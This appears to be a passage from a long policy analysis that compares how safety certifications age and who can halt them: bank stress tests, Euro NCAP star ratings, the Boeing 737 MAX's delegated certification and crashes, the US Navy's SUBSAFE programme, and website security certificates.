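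Supporters of the proposal replied that public comments would help the central bank find errors and improve its models (Federal Reserve, 2025). They have a point, since OFHEO had published its parameters and outsiders could therefore have spotted that they were outdated. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The yearly consultation forces the Federal Reserve to look at its models again, which nothing forced OFHEO to do. But the reforms also average each bank's results over two years, which will delay some warnings. A bank whose projected losses rise from 2% to 4% will show only 3% in the first year.

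### Stars with an expiry date

The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, has rated cars for safety since 1997. Its ratings are voluntary and go beyond the legal minimum. For example, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026), speed-limit assistance has been compulsory on new types of car since 2022, but Euro NCAP now also checks on real roads whether the system displays the right limit. A bad rating can embarrass a carmaker but cannot stop it from selling the car.

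The rules that took effect in 2026 are the largest revision since 2009. Euro NCAP (2025) scores each car out of 100 on four stages: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people during one, and helping rescuers afterwards. A car has to reach a minimum in every stage, so excellent airbags cannot make up for poor brakes. Some changes came from patterns in real accidents and others from drivers' complaints. For instance, many drivers found warning systems annoying, and a system that is switched off protects no one, so Euro NCAP now also judges how smoothly such systems work in everyday driving.

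Euro NCAP will keep the tests fixed for three years at a time. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* lists the next revisions for 2029 and 2032, so carmakers know years in advance when the tests will change.

Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating stays valid for the rest of the three-year period in which the car earned it and for the next two periods, then expires. Cars rated in January 2026 and December 2028 both keep their stars until the end of 2034, so a rating lasts between six and nine years.

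A rating can also end early. The maker has to confirm every year that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would still meet the original requirements. If it doesn't, Euro NCAP suspends the rating. Makers also have to report a planned facelift about four months ahead, and if they don't, Euro NCAP may assume that the new version falls short. This puts the burden of proof on the maker, but Euro NCAP still relies largely on what the maker reports, as the American regulators did with Volkswagen.

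The two regimes aged in different ways.

| | OFHEO's capital test | Euro NCAP's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the standard | The regulator, after public comment and within limits set by Congress | Euro NCAP itself |
| Evidence behind it | Loans made in 1979–97 and house prices from 1984–93 | Accident patterns, test experience and drivers' complaints |
| How often it changes | No schedule; no new estimates in six years | Every three years |
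| How long a result lasts | One quarter | Six to nine years, with yearly checks |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac always had a recent test result, but the test itself was old. Frequently renewing a certificate does not make up for an outdated standard. Euro NCAP, by contrast, revises its test, though a car's rating may still come from a version it has since replaced. Both tests had published rules, so publication does not explain why only one was revised. Euro NCAP can change its rules without asking a legislature or defending its budget against the companies it rates.

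### From five stars to none

Fiat launched this version of the Punto in 2005 and made no major changes to it over the next 12 years. It was still selling strongly in Italy when Euro NCAP retested it in 2017 and gave it zero stars, the programme's first zero-star rating.

The fall looks worse than it was, because the two ratings measured different things. The five stars in 2005 covered only adult occupants. Children and pedestrians had separate ratings of three stars each, according to Carbuyer's *Zero-star safety rating for Fiat Punto*. By 2017 Euro NCAP gave a single overall rating that also included driver assistance. The Punto scored 51% for adults, 43% for children and 52% for pedestrians; Car Throttle's *The Fiat Punto Just Received A Zero Star Euro NCAP Crash Test* reports some of these figures. Those scores would have earned it two stars, according to The Courier's *Fiat Punto becomes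 first car to score zero star safety rating*. It lost both stars because it scored zero for driver assistance. Its only standard feature in that category was a seatbelt reminder for the driver, according to Wheels24's *Fiat's Punto scores zero stars for safety* (2017).

A Punto protected its driver as well in 2017 as it had in 2005, but the other cars on sale had changed. A buyer who compared its old five stars with a new car's five would have misjudged how the two compared. Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* gives this as the reason for rating older models again. Most of the other facelifted cars in that round dropped to three stars, but the Toyota Yaris kept its five. Under the present rules, the Punto's original rating would have expired by the end of 2013.

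The retest does not measure how many more people were hurt in Puntos than in newer cars. To find out whether star ratings predict injuries, researchers have to compare crash records for cars that have similar weights and similar drivers, since careful people may be more likely to choose highly rated cars. They also have to separate ratings from different periods, or they will treat the 2005 Punto as equal to a five-star car from 2017.

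### What revision costs

Carmakers can fairly object that every revision makes them redesign and retest their cars, and that buyers cannot follow a standard that keeps changing. Euro NCAP acknowledges the pressure on makers. It lets versions of the same model share results, accepts some of the makers' own test data, and charges nothing extra for versions included in the first assessment. It can also reuse many results from its Australasian counterpart.

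The loss of comparability is harder to avoid. In 2034 a showroom could display two five-star cars, one tested under the 2026 rules and the other under the 2032 rules. A date on each rating helps only buyers who know that the rules changed. A tougher test also doesn't always mean fewer stars. The first two cars rated under the 2026 rules, a BMW and a Zeekr, both got five, as The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports.

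A simple calculation shows how to balance the costs. Suppose that each revision costs C, and that each year of a standard's age adds h to the harm it lets through per year. If the interval between revisions is T years, the average yearly cost is

C/T + hT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2C/h). With C = 9 and h = 2, in any unit, the best interval is three years and the yearly cost is 6. Revising every year costs 10, and so does revising every nine years. If the products change four times as fast, so that h = 8, the best interval halves to a year and a half. Expensive revisions are thus a reason to revise less often, but not to stop.

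The formula assumes that a standard decays steadily, but OFHEO's did not. Its default forecasts were only slightly too low from 2002 to 2006, then the errors grew dramatically within months. A regulator that revised on fixed dates could easily have missed this change. An update trigger would have helped, such as a rule that OFHEO must re-estimate its models whenever actual defaults exceeded the forecast by half for two quarters in a row. To apply the rule, OFHEO would only have needed to compare its old forecasts with the defaults that followed.

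## The Boeing 737 MAX and approval delegated to its maker

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe to fly. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing employees had done part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

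The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's tone is harsh, but most of the facts below come from Boeing's and the FAA's records.

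### A new aircraft on an old certificate

*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, describes several approvals an airliner needs. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the regulations. A production certificate confirms that the factory can keep building aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. To earn a type certificate, the maker shows through analysis, laboratory work and test flights that the design meets each rule. Someone acting for the FAA must then accept the evidence.

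A maker that modifies an approved design can ask for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Unchanged parts can then stay under older rules. Changed parts must generally meet current rules, but the FAA can excuse them if compliance would add little safety or be impractical. The MAX was the 12th variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Unlike American mortgage regulators, who had kept an outdated test, aviation regulators had updated their rules, but they could exempt a new aircraft from some of them.

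Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults to the pilots and helps them decide which to handle first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the 737 MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. The House committee thinks such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

There are good reasons to let a maker carry approvals over to a new version of an aircraft. Decades of safe flying are better evidence for a part than most tests could provide, and pilots who know one version have less to learn about the next. But that safety record comes from the old combination of parts. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, and the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the new software so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s.

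Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to its predecessor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before switching to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training instead, which it estimated would take about two hours.

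### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets approved companies do certification work for it under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays the "authorised representatives" in its unit, but they represent the FAA when they check whether a design complies. To report bad news, a representative had to confront their own employer, whereas an auditor in Gujarat risked losing a client.

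In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its height, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how many gave in to the pressure.

The FAA has to understand a system to decide well which work on it to delegate. After the crashes, it commissioned a review by specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, published as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about the new software to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project.

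### An assumption about how fast pilots react

The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. When the reading was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors, so a false reading from that sensor could activate it.

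Aircraft engineers classify failures by how much harm they could do. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, is allowed to happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and it must take more than one fault to cause it.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in ordinary flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly notice the movement and correct it. FAA guidance is that pilots should respond within four seconds to a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when it should not. Boeing assessed that a response slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. The rating therefore depended on how fast Boeing assumed pilots would react. A catastrophic rating would have required the failure to be 10,000 times rarer and would have barred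 MCAS from relying on one sensor.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the failure in a flight simulator and described the result as catastrophic. This was a strong reason to test more crews, although one slow response does not show how most pilots would react. Boeing recorded the event in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not change its assumption.

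In March 2016, the programme's managers made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, raising the most it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed, and its hazard assessment still listed the earlier limit. The chief engineer who approved the change later told investigators he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

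The table shows how little of this reached the FAA, according to the House committee.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | No record that Boeing told the FAA, although at least four authorised representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan told the FAA |
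| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS | The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know of the change until after the first crash |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing told the FAA only after the first crash |

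Not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. Boeing says it had no duty to share the documents that mentioned the simulator test. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that separate groups of officials had received the details in fragments, which made it hard to recognise the system's importance.

Boeing's representatives had found the most important faults. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS could act on false data if a single sensor failed. Another raised the same danger after the 2016 test flight, but colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted it. More thorough testing would have helped, but the FAA also needed a way to learn what the people checking the aircraft on its behalf already suspected.

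### The first crash

Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, nearly lost the aircraft a day before it crashed. According to the House committee's summary of the Indonesian accident report, a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor, and its false readings activated MCAS on the next flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The crew landed safely, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches.

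On 29 October 2018 another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Poor maintenance and the incomplete log contributed to the accident, but certification is supposed to ensure that one bad sensor cannot bring down an airliner.

### What the FAA ordered instead of grounding

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. It had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. Boeing explained the system to airlines three days later, after some of them had asked about it. By then the FAA had decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

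In December, FAA engineers estimated the danger of leaving MCAS unchanged, even with the directive in force. They assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. They predicted about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the expected 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. They expected a fix from Boeing by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

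The House committee equates the estimate of 15 fatal crashes to one every two years. That overstates the short-term danger the engineers had predicted, because the estimate covers 4,800 aircraft and only a few hundred existed. If each flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. With 350 to 400 aircraft in service, the chance of a crash between December and July would have been 2% to 3%, which officials may well have seen as a small risk for a short time. But if an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the estimate implies one crash per 29 million flight hours, a rate about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

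The estimate was probably also much too low. Of the two airline crews that had faced the failure by then, one had crashed and the other had recovered with the help of a third pilot. The directive may have improved the odds for later crews, but the FAA assumed that 99 in 100 would recover. If one crew in ten had failed instead, the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in five.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two accidents, bringing the fleet to 387. Measured by fleet size, the use that continued after the failure (s in the first section's formula) was about 1.6 times its earlier level.

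Boeing and the FAA both reviewed the certification of MCAS after the first crash, and neither found a breach of the rules. Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had identified the danger of false readings but had relied on judgement instead of analysing it. They had also considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. In a draft review in February 2019, the FAA questioned some assumptions but said they required no corrective action. The House committee argues that if an aircraft this dangerous complied with the rules, the rules must be inadequate. At the least, the rules relied heavily on engineers' untested judgement.

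### The second crash and the order of the groundings

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor began giving false readings soon after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times before the crash.

China's aviation authority was the first to ground the MAX. By 12 March, authorities in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had followed, as had airlines in several other countries. The European Union then grounded it across all member states. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March. The FAA followed later that day, after Boeing called with new information and the agency identified similarities between the two crashes.

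The FAA could have grounded the aircraft at any time, but it waited for evidence that the aircraft was dangerous. Other authorities grounded it while its safety was still uncertain. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said none of them had given the FAA data that would justify a grounding, and they may have had little. But two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar circumstances, and another fatal crash would have been worse than the money lost to an unnecessary grounding.

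The other authorities were right about the MAX, but that does not prove that regulators should ground every aircraft after an unexplained accident. Regulators could agree on an update trigger in advance, such as a rule that grounds a new aircraft type after two similar accidents within a year, until investigators have ruled out a shared cause. This rule would not have prevented the Ethiopian crash, which was the second accident. Regulators would have needed a trigger that applied after the first, for example when their own risk estimate exceeded the limit for a catastrophic failure.

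The MAX stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. The first two safety issues FAA (2021) listed in its review of the redesign were the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands from MCAS.

### The case for delegation

The strongest practical argument for delegation is the shortage of government engineers. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. Fewer than 100 FAA engineers have historically worked directly on Boeing. Even if the FAA tripled its staff, it could not repeat all of Boeing's work, and Boeing's engineers would still know the aircraft better. Delegation also lets the FAA's specialists concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, as long as someone identifies it for them.

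Supporters of delegation can also point to the industry's safety record. The House committee itself writes of significant advances in aviation safety over the two decades before the crashes, when the FAA was relying on delegation. Flying can therefore be very safe under delegation, but delegation may not have caused the improvement, because better training, engines and air traffic control could have produced it.

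Keeping a decision inside government does not guarantee its independence either. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns that employees raised.

Boeing also defended its assumptions about pilots. In November 2018 one of its officials told the pilots' union at American Airlines that a sensor failure alone could not cause a disaster, because the trained pilot was part of the system. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later defended the design similarly. Aircraft designs normally rely on pilots to deal with many failures that engineers cannot eliminate, and the switches that stopped MCAS had worked the day before the Lion Air crash.

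The defence is weaker for MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, so a crew had to diagnose a system it had never heard of. Several failures could activate MCAS by mistake, and Boeing had never tested their combined effects on a crew in a simulator. In the Lion Air cockpit, several other warnings went off at the same time. A proper test of the assumption would have measured how long ordinary airline crews took to respond to such a failure in a simulator when they weren't expecting it.

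### The reforms of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but closed some of the gaps that MCAS had slipped through:

- Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how it could fail.
- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how people will respond.
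- The FAA approves the individual members of a company's delegated unit, and the law forbids their supervisors to interfere with their work.
- Large manufacturers must run a safety management system, which is a formal procedure for finding and reducing risks.

Under these rules, Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS, and the FAA would have had to examine the assumed reaction time. But the FAA still depends on the maker to describe its systems honestly, much as emissions regulators depended on Volkswagen. The company also still pays the representatives, whereas the US Navy's submarine programme divides approval power among separate authorities.

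The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, so Congress exempted them shortly before the deadline. In return, it required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Keeping cockpits similar for pilots is a reasonable argument for the exemption, but it was also the argument for giving the original MAX an older alerting system.

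### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) says the accident exposed sloppy work in Boeing's factories. In response, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. The cap was a partial use of stop authority. Boeing could keep selling aircraft but had a financial reason to improve their quality.

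The FAA, not Boeing's delegated staff, had signed the final certificate for that aircraft. It had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for every new MAX in November 2019, four years before the panel came loose, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. An independent signature at the end of production does little good if the inspector can no longer see the faulty part.

FAA officials had tried to return the authority to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the transport department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for doing so. Inspections of the 737 were finding more problems, and the case for the 787 was based on only three inspections. The accident five months later halted the plan.

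The FAA's next attempt at delegation was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). FAA (2026) reports that over eight months Boeing and the agency had "comparable production quality findings". On 20 July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for risks earlier in production, when they would have had a better chance of finding the fault in the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

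Having Boeing and the FAA inspect in alternating weeks allowed a useful comparison, because both inspected aircraft from the same factories. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. But they knew that the FAA was comparing the results, whereas the researchers in Gujarat also checked auditors who did not expect to be checked. The FAA's announcement gives no figures, and similar findings could also mean that both groups missed the same faults. Now that Boeing signs off aircraft every week, occasional unannounced re-inspections would show whether its standards have held.

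Airworthiness certificates are only part of what the FAA delegates. Even after two crashes and the door-plug accident, it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation in May 2025 for three years. The authority that Boeing regained in July 2026 covers finished aircraft built to an approved design, so it does not let the company approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

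## The US Navy's submarine safety programme and the power to stop

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that each of its submarines can keep the sea out and return to the surface if it floods. The Navy began the programme in 1963 after the loss of the submarine USS Thresher, and no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk since. Engineers and safety staff outside the project can keep a submarine in port, whereas the Boeing staff who raised doubts about MCAS worked for the company that wanted the aircraft certified.

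### The loss of USS Thresher

Thresher, a nuclear submarine and the first of its class, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people aboard died. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction:

1. At least one silver-brazed joint in the pipework probably failed, and seawater flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped it.
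2. Salt spray caused short circuits, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion.
3. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes.

Thresher had about 3,000 of these joints. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14% were substandard. If those joints were typical, the submarine had about 420 substandard ones, or between 270 and 610 after allowing for sampling error. This was a clear warning, but the checks had been allowed only on condition that they did not delay the submarine, and it went to sea.

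Leveson (2011) adds in *Engineering a Safer World*, a safety engineering textbook, that records of the work on Thresher were incomplete or missing.

### What the certificate covers

The Navy set up SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, while SUBSAFE aims only to keep the hull watertight and to protect the systems a crew needs to recover from a flood. The Navy marks every structure, system and part that matters to these aims on each submarine's drawings, and SUBSAFE's strict rules apply only inside this "certification boundary". Leveson thinks the narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical and easier to accept. It also lets a crew know exactly what the certificate covers.

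Everything inside the boundary needs "objective quality evidence". Leveson defines this as any verifiable statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests. For a weld, it would include the welder's signed record of the work and the results of later tests. The Navy will not certify an item without such evidence, however well it was made. The programme also excludes probabilistic risk estimates, because they are usually impossible to verify. A similar rule would have prevented Boeing from relying on its engineers' judgement about false sensor readings without analysing the readings.

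This evidence shows that a submarine meets the requirements, but not that the requirements are good enough. The Navy changed them 37 times in the first 11 years, and programme directors from across the country meet twice a year to discuss further changes. When the Navy introduced computer-driven steering, it had to write rules for software. According to NASA (2002), which studied the programme for lessons about human space flight, the overarching rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine from its crew.

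### Keeping the certificate valid

A submarine serves for decades, and any repair could invalidate an earlier inspection. Work that could alter a certified part therefore follows a procedure called re-entry control. Someone authorises and plans the job, and the workers follow written instructions and sign for what they did. They then test the part, and an independent person reviews the records before the job can close. The submarine also needs regular inspections for damage from age and use. If it misses them, the Navy can forbid it to submerge.

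Auditors check individual submarines and the organisations that work on them. After construction or an overhaul of more than six months, they sample the submarine's records and installed equipment, and examine at least three critical components in depth. Other audits cover shipyards, contractors, the fleet and headquarters. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. They know the work well, but they may share the blind spots of the people they audit. They also assume that procedures comply and try to confirm it, which is almost the opposite of adversarial testing.

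The programme weakened in the 1980s. After several incidents and failures in SUBSAFE components, senior reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals. In 1985 the Navy created an independent safety office, and it extended its audits from individual submarines to whole organisations. The Navy had not lost a submarine since 1968, so the loss record alone would not have revealed the problem.

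### Who can keep a submarine from diving

The table shows how the Navy divided the decision in 2003, according to Sullivan. A similar division appears in Leveson's later account.

| Who | Main responsibility | Power to stop certification |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | The submarine's cost, schedule and quality | Can decline to present it for certification |
| Technical authority | Engineering requirements | Can refuse an exception or withhold agreement |
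| Safety and quality assurance office | Running SUBSAFE and auditing compliance | Can withhold agreement until someone resolves a problem |
| Certifying official, a senior officer | The final decision | Can refuse to sign |

The programme manager presents the evidence to the certifying official with the other two offices in the room, and any of them can halt the process. For an overhauled submarine, NASA lists seven parties that must agree before the crew rehearses operations at the dock: the squadron, the ship, the shipyard, the programme manager and three offices at headquarters. Sea trials follow, and then a second review before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

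A programme manager who wants an exception must formally ask the technical authority for it and also get the safety office's approval. If they refuse, the manager would have to find a superior who commands both sides. For a new submarine, NASA's organisation chart shows the manager under an assistant secretary of the Navy and the safety office under the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's top officer. The first person above both is the Secretary of the Navy.

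The separation is weaker for submarines already in service. Their programme managers belong to the same directorate as the safety office, and the head of that directorate signs the certificate after a major overhaul. A determined head could therefore put more pressure on the safety staff, although the technical requirements belong to a different part of the command.

### Two submarines that missed their overhauls

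The Navy has not always let the programme delay a submarine. USS Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy was under Cold War pressure to shorten such work. The Chief of Naval Operations approved a reduced overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion also lacked design changes that the Navy had judged necessary after Thresher sank, including a new emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks. It sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

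The missing inspections probably did not cause the loss. According to Leveson, a later study of the wreckage suggested that one of Scorpion's own torpedoes had exploded, and Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the sinking. But the decision to defer the inspections shows that the programme's power to stop a submarine depended on the support of the Navy's top officer.

The Navy made a different choice with USS Boise, which it did not send back to sea after the submarine lost its certification to dive in 2017. The Navy had planned to start Boise's overhaul in 2013 but kept postponing it, mainly for lack of shipyard space, according to The War Zone. Boise returned from its last deployment in January 2015. Admiral Daryl Caudle, now Chief of Naval Operations, called the delays "a dagger in my heart as a submarine officer", Breaking Defense reports. The Navy had spent almost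 $800 million and completed only 22% of the overhaul when it announced in April 2026 that it would retire the submarine (Talcott, 2026, *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*).

SUBSAFE did not cause most of that delay or expense, but it stopped the Navy from hiding a shortage of shipyard space by letting an overdue submarine keep diving.

### Losses before and after 1963

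Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. (Leveson lists 15.) At that rate, the Navy would have lost another 21 by 2026, but it has lost only one, the Scorpion, which was not certified.

That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses were already becoming rarer. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list happened between 1945 and 1963, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would still have lost ten or eleven more submarines by 2026. If losses occur independently, the chance of no more than one would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement.

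It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. Submarine designs, crew training, operations and the number of submarines at sea all changed over the same decades. The earlier losses also include all non-combat causes, whereas SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery. Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, the Navy did not have a random comparison group, which would have meant operating some submarines without SUBSAFE. Sullivan helped run the programme and Leveson learned about it from people who had worked in it, so neither is a detached judge.

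A collision in January 2005 provides more direct evidence. USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on, killing one crew member and badly damaging the bow. The pressure hull did not flood, the emergency system blew the ballast tanks as intended, and the submarine surfaced and returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE exists to certify those capabilities. The certified systems worked, although one accident cannot show how a submarine built to the older standards would have fared.

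### Falsified tests of hull steel

Some of the evidence behind the certificates was false for more than three decades. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. Fox News reports that its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. Those batches made up about half of the steel the foundry produced for the Navy. Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud and received 30 months in prison.

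The Navy relied on test results from the foundry's own laboratory. NASA reported in 2002 that supplier audits focused on how well a company controlled its processes. The naval shipyard that NASA visited also inspected critical material on arrival, using methods that did not damage it. Testing toughness usually means breaking a sample, so neither check was likely to expose an invented result. The most likely gap is that nobody outside the foundry regularly repeated its tests.

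A few repeat tests would probably have revealed the problem. If half of the batches were bad, retesting five at random would have found at least one bad batch about 97% of the time. Five batches were about 1% of the foundry's production for the Navy over those 32 years.

In May 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, told the Navy about the findings but then suggested that fraud was not the cause. According to *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020), the company admitted that its misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation and its efforts to deal with the risk. SUBSAFE depends on suppliers to report such problems promptly and accurately.

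The fraud affected 30 submarines. The Navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts and the danger, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). It kept affected submarines in service and monitors some of the substandard castings. In effect, it replaced the false test results with a new engineering assessment. That may have been reasonable, since designers normally specify more strength than a part needs. But the response was more flexible than the rule that nothing is certifiable without evidence would suggest, and the prosecutors' announcements include no findings that would let an outsider judge it.

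Submarines can evidently operate for years with steel castings that failed their tests, so a long period without sinkings does not prove that every certificate was accurate.

### Why the power to stop has mostly held

Leveson believes that most of what makes SUBSAFE effective could work in private industry, and notes that private contractors already make up most of the programme's workforce. She thinks the Navy and private companies differ mainly in their basic goals. The Navy's position also makes it much easier to say no.

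The Navy is the only customer for these submarines, so a builder that dislikes a ruling cannot sell the vessel to someone else or look for a more lenient certifier, as makers of medical implants could in Europe. The Navy also bears the consequences of a bad decision, since its own sailors crew the submarines, and designers and senior managers routinely join the sea trials. But the Navy buys, operates and certifies the same vessels, so it has to create independence within its own organisation.

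The Navy's shipbuilders are also not racing a competitor to launch first. For the Virginia class, the Navy's newest attack submarines when NASA visited, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding shared the work instead of competing for the contract. By contrast, an official with emergency powers to shut down an AI system would usually face a developer with many customers and several rivals. The Navy has felt competitive pressure from the Soviet Union, however, and Scorpion's shortened overhaul shows that such pressure could reduce maintenance.

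The Navy's willingness to accept delay matters as much as its formal rules. It kept Boise in port in peacetime, when it had other submarines to send. A wartime shortage of submarines would test that willingness more severely, and waiting would then carry military risks that SUBSAFE does not assess.

SUBSAFE's technical aim has also stayed the same. Seawater pressure at a given depth has not changed since 1963, and the specification for each new class builds on earlier ones, so old test results and repair records stay useful much longer than they would for a product whose dangers change with every version. When a safety office refuses to let a submarine dive, it can usually name the part that fails the standard, and the shipyard can repair and retest it.

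## Website security certificates and certifiers that lose their status

A website security certificate is a file that links a web address to a cryptographic key. Browsers use the certificate to check that they have reached the real site for that address and to encrypt the connection. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust.

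The certificate confirms who controls the address and, in the stricter kinds, which organisation runs it. It is not evidence that the operator is honest or the site well protected. A criminal who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it, and most phishing sites have one. For years browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a certified site. Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon in 2023, after only 11% of participants in its study understood what the padlock meant.

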